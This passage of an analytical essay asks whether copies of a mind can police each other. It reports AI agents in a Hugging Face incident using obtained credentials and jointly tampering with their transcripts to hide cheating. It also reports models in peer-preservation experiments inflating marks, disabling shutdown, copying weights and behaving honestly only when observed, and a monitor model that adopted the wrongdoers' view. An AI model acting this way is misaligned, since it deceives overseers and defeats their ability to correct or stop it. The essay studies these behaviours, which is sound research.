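The agents did have ways to restrain each other. They had developed signals such as HOLD, STOP and VETO for managing shared resources, and often followed them. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The teammate thanked it on returning. But these signals mostly protected the agents' joint project. One agent noted that there was no HOLD on some credentials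 it had obtained, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The ants' policing is limited in the same way, since it protects only the colony.

A veto could also protect an outsider. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access but doubted that this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. This single case suggests that s can be high among near-copies even when w is very low. However, the first agent already had doubts, so it was easier to stop than one determined to continue. Elsewhere, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan.

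Persuasion also worked, but mostly against restraint. Some agents pressed others to run experiments that would benefit the group but probably ruin the chances of the agents running them to complete their own tasks. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have given in after another agent urged it to honour its commitment.

The agents could not always tell who had sent a message, because anybody could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent, however, seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. This problem would be worse for human copies, because they would remember the same passwords and have the same voice.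 If a host received a request from copy four to pause copy seven, it would have to know that the request really came from copy four and not from an accomplice of copy seven.

Many agents also believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the belief led many of them to look for ways to hide the evidence. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. At least a dozen worked on a technique for doing so, and nearly a hundred reproduced it. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. Each agent thought it would fail only for what was in its own transcript, yet the agents worked on concealment together. Their reasoning contained very little about deceiving humans, so their failure to warn anyone seems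 to reflect a lack of interest in outsiders more than an agreement to stay silent.

An AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classified their motives. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, more agents joined because of a shared problem than out of loyalty. In a lineage, copies' sympathy with each other's motives would then be a greater danger than their loyalty to each other.

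Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model closely related to the agents they were investigating, to read most of the material. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule that out. They thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, and that better instructions would have reduced some of them. Apparently, adopting a wrongdoer's point of view can distort a monitor's report even when the monitor had no part in the wrongdoing.

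The agents had nearly identical dispositions and read the same messages, so their decisions were strongly correlated, like the errors of similar monitors. The incident therefore should not be counted as 700 separate tests of w. More than one model took part, and the agents on the board were a selected group, since most had found it while looking for a way to cheat. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may have made them more willing to follow each other's requests.

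Above all, no agent faced liability for what the others did, so the incident gives some idea of how near-copies with a common goal behave when they don't bear the losses of outsiders. A shared penalty might have led to more vetoes, or to more work on concealment. The attack seems to have ended mostly because of outside causes. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some external process, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the rest.

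### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Loyalty is easier to isolate in an experiment. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter et al. (2026) put AI models in office scenarios where doing the assigned job properly would lead to a peer model's shutdown, and did not ask them to protect the peer. In one scenario, the model had to mark 20 of the peer's answers, which were bad enough to put the peer below the threshold for staying in service. In another, it had to delete files from a server that held the peer's weights. The model learned about its past work with the peer from company records or a stored memory, which gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

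All eight models protected their colleagues in some form. They inflated marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied the colleague's weights to another server, or marked honestly only when they expected someone to be watching. They protected even uncooperative colleagues, and protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted colleague in 99.7% of trials. Having a colleague also made models resist their own shutdown more often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a colleague and 1% without one. If copies behave similarly, a copy with companions may be harder to stop and less likely to stop the others.

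The highest rates should be treated with some caution. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments with five of the models and found the same general pattern, in which models protected better colleagues more, but could not confirm the size of the effect. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed most, by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they tested that model again.

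The experiment's three conditions varied the work record of the protected colleague, another AI agent, but not whether that colleague was a copy, so the experiment did not directly measure loyalty between copies. The replication gives some reason to doubt that AI systems have any special loyalty to one another. It replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark, and found no significant difference across four models in how often the model protected the colleague. The models' leniency seems to extend to people. If so, an AI auditor from outside the lineage might be just as reluctant to report copy seven as copy four would be, and copies would be at no disadvantage in w compared with such an auditor.

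The models broke rules even when their reasoning acknowledged that they were doing so. When Kimi K2.5 protected a colleague, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification 99% of the time. Training may also change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. In the replication, the summed rate of misconduct for one small model, OLMo-3-7B, stayed at around 15% to 18% through three stages of training, but copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while marking honestly only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A lineage under pressure to stop its most visible cover-ups might likewise switch to less visible ones.

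Unlike most models, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to its colleague's shutdown, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the colleague deserved an appeal, according to Kahn. A copy who did this would still count as unwilling to act. But an authority can respond to an open refusal by sending somebody else, whereas a false report that all is well may lead it to stop looking.

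Copies might be more willing to report each other if the consequences were milder. Copy four might report copy seven if copy seven would then work under supervision and repay the money, but not if it would be deleted. The comparison with human employees is some evidence against this, because the models were about as protective when the penalty was losing a job as when it was being shut down, which is normally a worse fate. But the models may not have seen the two fates as very different. The model doing the marking also lost nothing when its colleague performed badly. An experiment that made it liable for the colleague's failures and varied the chance of discovery could show whether liability leads to honest marks or to better-hidden false ones.

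## How divergence after forking weakens the advantage

After a fork, copies become worse at foreseeing each other's wrongdoing because their situations and dispositions diverge. Their situations diverge at once. An hour after the fork, one copy is reading a hospital's payroll and another is looking through a builder's unpaid invoices. They are still the same person in nearly every respect, but neither knows what the other is working on. Their dispositions may take years to diverge, but five years later the copies may also differ in what they would do with a client's unguarded account.

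### What makes copies differ

Copy seven's work changes what she knows and what she believes she can get away with. A year with a careless client might teach her that nobody reads the monthly report. The people around her change her too. Colleagues who pad their expenses can make small thefts seem normal, and a new partner may help her pay off the old debt or run up another. Copy four won't know about any of this unless somebody tells her.

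The owner of an emulation could also change it deliberately. Shulman expects people to alter emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and thinks most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Even a small change of settings can affect behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record with forbidden tools when step-by-step reasoning was on, but refused outright when it was off.

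Copies would diverge even if nobody wanted them to. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a way to organise populations of small language models with identical parameters, attributes their differences to random sampling, different inputs and the private history each model builds up in memory. Even deterministic emulations would soon diverge, because two copies working as accountants in different offices would not receive the same input for long.

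A small difference between copies can grow over time. If copy seven wins at the casino in March while copy four is too busy to go, copy seven is more likely to go again in April. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a similar loop in mice, in which behaviour changes the brain and those changes affect later behaviour.

Differences in experience can produce very different conduct without any change in the underlying mind. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen isolated instances of Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands for 30 hours with no assigned task. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but each instance kept its own memory files, and the weights never changed. One instance invented versions of basketball and bowling and worked out how to reach the high ground.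 Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, never set foot on one, and laid out a new figure in blocks in each of 25 consecutive sessions. A third wrongly recorded that it should build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. When the experimenters erased that belief, it built taller towers.

An instance without the false belief would have mispredicted the third instance by asking what it would do itself. Reading the third instance's notes would have worked better. A simulation of fifty agents, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), supports this. When two agents exchanged memories and conversation state, each then acted on the material it had received. Persona also had an influence, since an agent with an authoritarian persona and another agent's memories scored between the two agents on a personality test.

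Some of copy four's knowledge from before the fork goes out of date faster than the rest. What she knows about copy seven's bank balance and mood is out of date within days, and the passwords she knows are useless once copy seven changes them. Her knowledge of copy seven's old excuses and tricks for making a ledger balance stays useful longer, because copy seven has little reason to unlearn them. Her knowledge of the theft from the charity tin stays accurate, but the theft becomes weaker evidence about copy seven as copy seven makes choices that copy four knows nothing about.

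Divergence also gives the copies new facts to learn about each other. At the fork, no copy's character makes it more likely to steal than the others. After five years, one copy's character may, and this is the kind of fact an authority hopes insiders will report. The other copies can learn it only by observing that copy, as a colleague would.

### How long the edge in knowledge lasts

A simple decay model gives an idea of the time involved. Let k₀ be the chance that copies notice a wrong at the time of the fork, and b the chance they would have with only generic knowledge, such as what accountants in general tend to do. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the time scale of divergence. After t years, the chance is

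k(t) = b + (k₀ − b)e^(−t/τ)

When t equals τ, about 37% of the copies' extra knowledge remains, and in the long run k falls to b. Suppose an outsider's chance of noticing, k_O, stays constant. Setting k(t) equal to k_O and solving for t gives the time at which the copies' edge in knowledge ends:

t* = τ ln[(k₀ − b)/(k_O − b)]

This works only if k_O lies between b and k₀. An outsider who does worse than b, the level generic knowledge gives, never catches up, and one who does better than k₀ was ahead from the start.

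With the invented values k₀ = 0.6, b = 0.2, k_O = 0.3 and τ = 2 years, the copies' advantage over an outside auditor lasts 2 × ln 4, or about 2.8 years. If the auditor notices 40% of wrongs instead of 30%, the advantage lasts half as long, 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years.

Copies stop outperforming the outsider sooner than this, because they don't act on everything they notice. Suppose the outsider notices 30%, always acts, and succeeds as often as the copies do. As k(t) falls, the copies must act on a rapidly rising share of what they notice to match the outsider.

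| Years since the fork | Wrongs the copies notice | Share they must act on to match the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 68% |
| 2 | 35% | 86% |
| 2.8 | 30% | 100% |

Copies who act on 70% of what they notice would fall behind after about 13 months. Their willingness to act may also change. A copy who has given up gambling may find copy seven's excuses less persuasive, but may also care less about what happens to her.

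A single time scale is probably too simple if the copies' circumstances change faster than their characters. Suppose that at the fork, 25 of the copies' 40 extra percentage points come from knowing each other's circumstances and fade with a τ of six months, while the other 15 come from shared dispositions and fade with a τ of nine years. The copies' advantage over the outsider who notices 40% then ends after about eight months instead of 1.4 years, but their advantage over the one who notices 30% lasts 3.7 years instead of 2.8. The slow-fading part of the advantage is small but persistent, so it makes a substantial difference only where outside monitoring is poor.

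### Animals and people who start out alike

Some evidence on how fast dispositions diverge comes from clonal fish. The Amazon molly is an all-female species whose daughters are genetically identical to their mothers. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) raised some newborn mollies alone and others in groups of four for the first 7 or 28 days. At seven weeks, they measured four times how far each fish swam in five minutes. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation, and being raised in a group at first made no significant difference. The clones varied about as much as fish of a related non-clonal species.

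Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues followed up with *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), for which they photographed 26 mollies every three seconds of the day for their first ten weeks. The fish already differed consistently on the first day. These differences then grew, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in the tenth. *Born This Way*, a later experiment with 107 mollies, also traced individuality to before birth and found it robust to the stress of predator cues.

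Emulated copies would start out more alike than these fish, since they have no equivalent of the weeks before birth in which the mollies became different. The growth of the mollies' differences after birth is more relevant to the copies. The mollies lived in tanks that the researchers had made as similar as they could, whereas the accountants work in ten different offices, which could make them diverge more. But the fish were developing from birth, and the accountant is an adult with settled habits, which could make the copies diverge less.

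Mice also grow apart in shared surroundings. In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred mice in one large, varied enclosure. The mice's exploring habits diverged over time, and those that covered more ground tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. According to Scientific American, the researchers followed them for three months, or 10% to 15% of a mouse's lifespan, equivalent to eight to twelve years of an eighty-year human life. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar progressive divergence among genetically identical mice in a social enclosure. Company seems to matter more for mice than it did for the mollies, so it is hard to tell from animal studies how much an accountant's colleagues would change her.

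Human twins give a rough idea of where divergence might stop. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood and found that genes accounted for 49% to 53% of the variation in a general personality factor at every stage. The rest came from measurement error and influences that twins do not share, while growing up in the same home made no detectable contribution. Identical twins therefore remained about half alike on this measure. If copies behave like that, their dispositions may stop diverging well before they differ as much as strangers do, and k would level off above b. An outsider who notices less than that level would then never overtake the copies.

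Some of the changes in how twins differ are random. *Nonshared environment* argues that chance can create lasting differences early on and also alter people from one age to the next. Studies that select pairs in which only one twin has a disorder will miss these later changes, because the method assumes that the difference between the twins is stable.

Studies that test the same people repeatedly come closer to measuring τ. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that students' scores on five personality traits correlated with their earlier scores at an average of 0.68 after three years and 0.56 after six. Measurement error accounts for part of the gap between these correlations and 1. Assuming the questionnaire's reliability was 0.8, the underlying traits correlated at about 0.85 and 0.70.

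Those figures compare a person with her earlier self, but copy four needs to predict another copy, who has also been changing. Suppose someone had copied every student in the first year and the copies then changed independently. The traits of a student's two copies would correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, after three years and 0.49 after six. Two copies therefore drift apart about twice as fast as either drifts from the original. These correlations imply a τ of eight or nine years, compared with two years in the first example.

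Copies in the same profession might stay closer than that. Over the six years, the medical students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, and a change that training produces in everyone does not make copies differ from each other. But these results come from personality questionnaires, and honesty with money may be less stable. The best available counterpart to the decay model is a 2025 meta-analysis of people's appetite for risk, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. It divides the variation between people into random error, lasting differences and differences that fade, and estimates how quickly the fading occurs. Lasting and fading differences together made up only about 18% of the variation in how often people reported taking ethical risks, compared with 91% for smoking. Any estimate of τ for embezzlement would therefore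 have to come from very noisy data.

The advantage may also decay unevenly. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed students through college and found that, for most traits, scores changed more between the first two rounds of testing than between the last two. Copies might similarly diverge fastest in their first months with new clients and then settle. A single event, such as a bereavement or a large gambling win, could also change one of them in a day.

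Copy four may underestimate how much copy seven has changed since the fork. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* argues that people overestimate how stable personality is, and a copy who makes the same mistake will keep predicting what the copy seven she remembers would do.

### Drift in language models

Instances of a language model keep the same weights while they work, so they drift only through their context. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long coding sessions and, with the session so far as context, asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python and explain why. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. In one representative session, 17 of 23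 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. It persisted through the automatic summaries that coding tools use to shorten a long session, but a reminder of about 78 tokens mostly removed it. If k followed this pattern, it would drop within hours of the fork, stay roughly level, and recover after a short reminder, such as a telephone call.

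Instances can drift from a fresh state without diverging from each other. A model shifted about as much after text from an unrelated session, or its own session shuffled, as after its own session in the right order. Two instances busy with different coding jobs would therefore probably shift in the same direction and still predict each other well, while an instance that had just started would predict both poorly. A lineage that kept one fresh copy in reserve as a monitor might be choosing the member least able to predict the rest.

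The size of the effect is uncertain. Ding and colleagues' five AI judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift, although they agreed better about which models shifted more. An extension in September 2026 found a shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

The kind of work an instance does also seems to affect how far it drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models and detected drift most often in therapy-like conversations and conversations about philosophy, while the models generally stayed stable in coding conversations. Ding and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this, but they scored what models said about their preferences, after far longer sessions. An instance that spends its day consoling people may well diverge more from a coding instance than two coding instances do from each other.

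Arguments and reading can change a model's opinions too. In Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading texts in depth. The experimenters also measured behaviour, using tasks in which a model's choice of tool implied an opinion. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed within a few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. After researching political topics for itself, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its choices. Copy four could therefore ask copy seven whether she still thinks it wrong to borrow from a client, get the old answer, and learn little about what copy seven now does.

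Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which is why Blandfort and Pawar's retrained models partly described their earlier behaviour. Copy four's picture of copy seven is similarly out of date, because it is based on the accountant at the time of the fork.

After forking, copies may share faults for longer than they share knowledge. According to *Cognitive Cells*, private memories make instances behave differently, but the weights still give them common biases. The ten accountants could lose track of each other's circumstances within months, yet all keep the mistaken lesson about harmless ledger entries for decades. They would then have lost most of their advantage as monitors but would still make correlated errors.

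### Shulman and Hanson on starting again

Shulman proposes to prevent divergence. Copies would work for a short time, then consent to deletion, and fresh copies of the same saved state would replace them. He grants that copies' values would ordinarily diverge as their experiences differed, but regular replacement leaves no time for this. For a job that takes longer to learn, the lineage could save a copy's state once it had learned what it needed, and start further copies from that state.

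Whether anyone would consent depends partly on what she thinks counts as survival. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Shulman also observes that an original who cares equally about two future copies has a reason to make them care equally about each other, and could arrange this before the fork.

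In the decay model, restarting all the copies every T years keeps their average chance of noticing at

b + (k₀ − b)(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

With the first set of invented numbers, the average over ten years is 28% without restarts, 51% with yearly restarts and 59% with monthly ones, so yearly restarts provide most of the benefit. Switching from yearly to monthly adds eight percentage points, but it would cut the average accountant's experience of her client's business from six months to about two weeks.

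Hanson objects to that loss of experience in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that a lineage which allows only short-lived copies of one central version can suffer from "greatly reduced innovation". Copies who work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge these adaptations into one mind. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in it.

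Saving a new state after the learning is done does not fully answer the objection. Copy four would have to restart from a state that includes knowledge of the hospital's payroll, and copy seven from one that includes knowledge of the builder's invoices. The lineage would then need ten different saved states and would have to update each one whenever its client's business changed.

The island experiment gives some idea of how much skill a restart erases. Cloos and colleagues gave their experienced instances and thirteen fresh ones an hour to build five-block towers. Of the experienced instances, 62% built more than two, compared with 15% of the fresh ones. On another task, experienced instances moved an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while fresh ones moved 3.5. But experience sometimes hurt performance. In a contest to build the tallest tower, two experienced instances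 stacked four blocks, fewer than any fresh instance. A restart erases false beliefs along with skills. The experimenters could remove a single belief because the memories were text files, but nobody knows how to remove one from an emulated brain.

Shulman would also test copies for loyalty, so a lineage could in principle let its members specialise and restart only those whose values had changed. Hanson thinks values may not be separable from the rest of a large mind the way a small file is from a program, and that they may change as parts of the system adapt to different local conditions. He therefore expects that detecting and eliminating such changes "might in general be quite expensive". Staged tests support his view to some extent, since clearing one copy for one kind of situation takes about 150 clean runs.

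He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the coordination Shulman wants without shared values, particularly since copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. But in a note added to the post, he concedes that an efficient labour market would fill some ranges of tasks entirely with copies of one intensively trained emulation. He adds that these copies would find it easier to agree on values, and so could coordinate "a bit better".

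Hanson seems right about very short lives for accounting, because most of the job is knowing the client. Shulman's proposal is more plausible for work that starts afresh every day, such as checking receipts, where a copy forgets little of value. But a copy who does such work also has less opportunity to plan a long fraud, so the jobs where restarts best preserve the copies' knowledge of each other are also those where clients have the least need for it. Restarts would also erase a thief's memory of her theft, so the client would still need an independent log. A law that accepts that copies diverge could instead limit liability to recent forks.

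### Keeping in touch

Copies could make up for lost similarity by talking to each other, but any colleague who had the same conversations would hear the same news. If copy four and copy seven spoke for an hour every week, copy four might hear that the bookkeeper has left and that copy seven has met someone. This would replace the knowledge that goes out of date fastest.

In the decay model, contact raises b. Suppose weekly conversations let any close colleague notice 40% of copy seven's wrongs, and let another copy notice 70% just after the fork. If τ is two years, the copy's margin over the colleague shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18 after one year and 2.5 after five. The copy never does worse than the colleague, but after five years, coming from the same original helps her notice very little that the colleague would miss.

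Some of the monitoring advantage might last longer than the model implies. Copy four remembers exactly what the accountant was like at the fork, so she may notice that copy seven has stopped worrying about a debt that used to keep them both awake. Copy seven may also tell copy four things she would hide from a colleague. Lineage liability could reduce that candour, though, because copy seven would know that her theft might cost copy four $10,000, giving copy four a reason to report what she hears.

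Contact does little to keep people alike. *Classroom Placement and Twins’ Social Behaviors in Elementary School* compared twins who shared a classroom with twins in separate ones. Those who shared one were more alike in a few behaviours at certain ages, such as anxiety at six and social withdrawal at twelve, but sharing explained only 2.7% to 5.9% of the variation in how alike the twins were. The association was no stronger for identical twins than for fraternal ones. Parents and schools may also be more likely to keep similar twins together, which would make the effect of contact even smaller.

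Conversation can even create differences among language-model agents. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), ten agents without preset personalities developed different ones as they exchanged messages. An invented idea about trees also spread among them.

Conversation may be more useful for correcting mistakes that only one copy makes. Cloos and colleagues suggest having agents share their discoveries, because different instances had recorded different false beliefs. Copy four could tell copy seven that a supposed tax exemption does not exist, but not if both had come to believe in it before the fork. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, discussion among copies left their shared error as large as before.

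Copies who talk mostly to each other may also drift together. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself, and discusses the idea that a model without a human partner settles into the mode its training reinforced most. Accountants who drifted this way would still predict each other well. But if all ten came to think of borrowing from clients as normal, a colleague from another lineage would be more likely to object.

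## How the number of copies changes monitoring

With only ten accountants, each copy can keep up with the rest, but a lineage of software minds could have thousands or millions of members. Among n copies, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten copies form 45 pairs, a thousand form 499,500, and a million form about 500 billion. If every pair talked for an hour a week, each of ten copies would spend nine hours a week talking to the others. Each of a thousand copies would need 999 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

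Monitoring doesn't require every copy to watch every other, however. If the copies form a ring in which each one watches the next, the work per copy is the same for a million as for ten. The ring is less safe, because if the thief's watcher misses a theft in a group of ten, the eight other copies aren't watching the thief. But the growth in pairs doesn't by itself make monitoring impractical. It is more doubtful whether each copy would do her share.

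### What one check is worth to the copy who makes it

Suppose the lineage faces a possible fine of $1,000,000, which its members would split evenly. Checking another copy's books costs the checker $5 and lowers the chance of the fine by one percentage point, so it saves the lineage $10,000 on average. The checker's share of that saving is $1,000 among ten copies, $10 among a thousand and one cent among a million. A copy who cares only about her own money stops checking once the lineage has more than 2,000 members.

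The average bill, by contrast, stays about the same as the lineage grows. If 2% of accountants each steal $90,000 a year and can't repay it, lineage liability costs each copy about $1,800 a year on average. In a lineage of ten, most years pass without a theft, but a single theft costs each of the other nine copies $10,000, and one of them might have prevented it with a telephone call. In a lineage of a million, about 20,000 copies steal every year, and the bill resembles an insurance premium that no single copy can noticeably change. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* treats insurance as a form of collective responsibility that is especially attractive for unavoidable harms, but copies are supposed to prevent these thefts.

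A larger lineage also gives each copy less incentive to stay silent. Reporting a theft after the money is gone costs each innocent copy $10,000 in a lineage of ten, but only nine cents in a lineage of a million, where a $100 reward from the client would easily outweigh the loss. A very large lineage of self-interested copies would therefore do little monitoring, but a member who discovered a theft by accident would have almost no financial reason to hide it.

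Compensation in a civil case cannot exceed the harm, so each person's share falls as the group grows. A legislature could preserve the incentive to monitor by making each copy bear the full penalty, as each person does in a criminal case. But if every copy had to pay $10,000 whenever another one stole, a million copies would pay about $10 billion for a theft of $90,000.

Medieval England's shared fines illustrate the problem. Under frankpledge, men belonged to groups called tithings, which paid a fine if they failed to produce a member who had committed a crime. In the twelfth century the usual fine, half a mark, was so heavy that a sheriff sometimes had to wait a year or more for it. By 1285 it was worth much less and no longer gave people enough reason to catch a fugitive neighbour. Edward I then made the inhabitants of each hundred, a subdivision of a county, responsible for robberies.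 *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* argues that a fine on such a large group deterred too little because each inhabitant paid only a small part of it.

### Copies who treat the lineage's losses as their own

Copies might avoid this problem if they cared about each other's money. Suppose copy four values another copy's dollar at one-thousandth of her own. In a lineage of a million, the $10,000 saving is worth about $10 to her, so she makes the $5 check. Even very weak concern is enough if it extends to all million copies, not just the few she knows. After a theft, however, the same concern gives her a reason not to report it, because she counts what a report would cost the others as well as her own nine cents.

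There is a little evidence that AI models care what happens to their copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research on whether models resist being shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy. They may have minded shutdown less when they assumed that other copies existed. But the prompt also said that they would never run again, and that warning might have had the same effect on a model that didn't care about its copies.

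A copy might also check even if she doesn't care about the others. She could reason that the other copies think as she does and will reach the same decision, so in effect she is choosing between everyone checking and nobody checking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The usual objection is that her decision doesn't cause the others' decisions, so by checking she only loses $5. A defender can reply that if she accepts the objection, she should expect every copy to accept it, and the lineage will pay more fines. The defender's argument is strongest for copies because they share habits of thought as well as standards of reasoning. But a copy with a free afternoon and a copy in the middle of tax season may still decide differently.

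Superrational copies could also waste a lot of effort on checking. Suppose the chance of the fine starts at 2%, and each $5 check halves whatever chance remains. If all million copies check, they spend $5 million to avoid a $1 million fine. If they can only choose between all checking and none checking, they should choose none and accept an expected fine of $20,000. It would be much better for eleven of them to check. The eleventh check saves $9.77, while a twelfth would save only $4.88, less than its cost.

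| Copies in the lineage | Checker's own share of the first saving | Checks that self-interested copies would make | Best number for the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 1 or 2 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | 0 | 11 |

(The table assumes that each copy makes at most one check. Correlated error would reduce the useful number, since later checkers would tend to miss what earlier ones missed.)

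The copies therefore need a way to choose the eleven. If each copy decided at random whether to check, the best probability would be about 15 in a million. Checks and remaining fines would then cost the lineage about $86 on average, compared with $65 if it assigned the job to eleven named copies. This method also fails if identical copies draw identical random numbers, because then either all of them will check or none will. A published rota avoids both problems but lets copy seven see who is watching her. The lineage would do best to have someone draw the names secretly and tell only the copies chosen.

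### Games with copies and with people

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) partially tests whether models cooperate more with themselves. Four language models played a repeated public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. The experimenters told the models either that they were playing against another AI agent or that they were playing against themselves. Being told they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much the models cooperated, increasing cooperation in some settings and reducing it in others.

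A superrational player who believed that its opponents were copies should have contributed more in every setting. The models may not have believed this, or a model may have expected little generosity from itself and held back. More reasoning may not help, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which *The AI in the Mirror* cites, reports that reasoning models become free riders in such games. The games also leave out the problem of duplicated effort, because contributing to a pool remains useful when everyone else does it. None of the roughly 1,200 near-copies in the Hugging Face attack warned a human. Free riding would explain this, but so would their apparent lack of interest in outsiders.

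Experiments with people give more reason for optimism about large groups. Some people pay to punish free riders even when they get nothing back, which in theory a selfish player would never do in a group of any size. Economists call this tendency strong reciprocity. Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing free-riders*, simulated groups whose members used strategies that people had used in the laboratory, to predict the effect of group size. He then tested the predictions with real groups, varying both the number of members and what they could find out about each other. Large groups contributed at least as much as small ones because their members punished free riders almost as often. Contributions fell when members found it harder to monitor one another.

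Carpenter's result suggests that as a lineage grows, monitoring depends less on the number of copies than on what each copy can see. An earlier economic model of tribal law, which *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* summarises, implies instead that members have less incentive to provide security as the group becomes larger and richer. Both could be right at different scales. A laboratory group is tiny compared with a million copies, and a free rider there takes money directly from the people who can punish him. Copy seven's theft costs each of a million copies nine cents, which is unlikely to make any of them angry enough to spend $5.

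### Audits, specialists and small groups

A lineage could require every copy to pay for random audits instead of relying on volunteers. In the earlier inspection game, an audit rate just above 10% made theft unprofitable, and that rate depends on the thief's gain and penalty, not on the number of copies. If an audit costs $500, each copy would pay about $50 per period whether the lineage had a hundred members or a million. The accountant could agree to this charge before the fork, so no copy could later refuse to pay while benefiting from the audits.

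Alternatively, some copies could monitor full-time. Suppose a monitor costs $100,000 a year and watches 99 accountants, who together would steal about $178,000. She must stop 56% of those thefts to cover her salary. If she watches 300 accountants, stopping about 19% is enough, but in a working year of 2,000 hours she has less than seven hours for each.

In the frankpledge system, one or two men of means and standing in a tithing served as chief pledges, who had to pay when the others could not. Since they could expect to pay more, they had more reason to use their influence to identify an offender. A lineage could similarly make its monitor personally liable for part of any theft she should have caught.

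After a few years, though, a specialised monitor's habits drift away from those of the copies she watches, because she no longer works with clients. If she also draws a salary, owes nothing when a theft succeeds and relies mainly on logs, she may be doing the same job as an outside auditor, with few advantages over one. A regulator could hire her on the same terms. The lineage could slow this drift by replacing her each year with a fresh fork of a working accountant, but each replacement would have to learn the monitor's job.

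This weakens the case for fining everyone else. Levinson assumes that group members do the monitoring themselves, but here they only pay for it. A compulsory fee would raise the same money without fining anyone for another copy's theft. The best reply is that liability gives members a reason to choose a good monitor and dismiss a bad one. That reason is strong among ten copies, but among a million, each member's stake in the choice is almost as small as her stake in a single act of monitoring.

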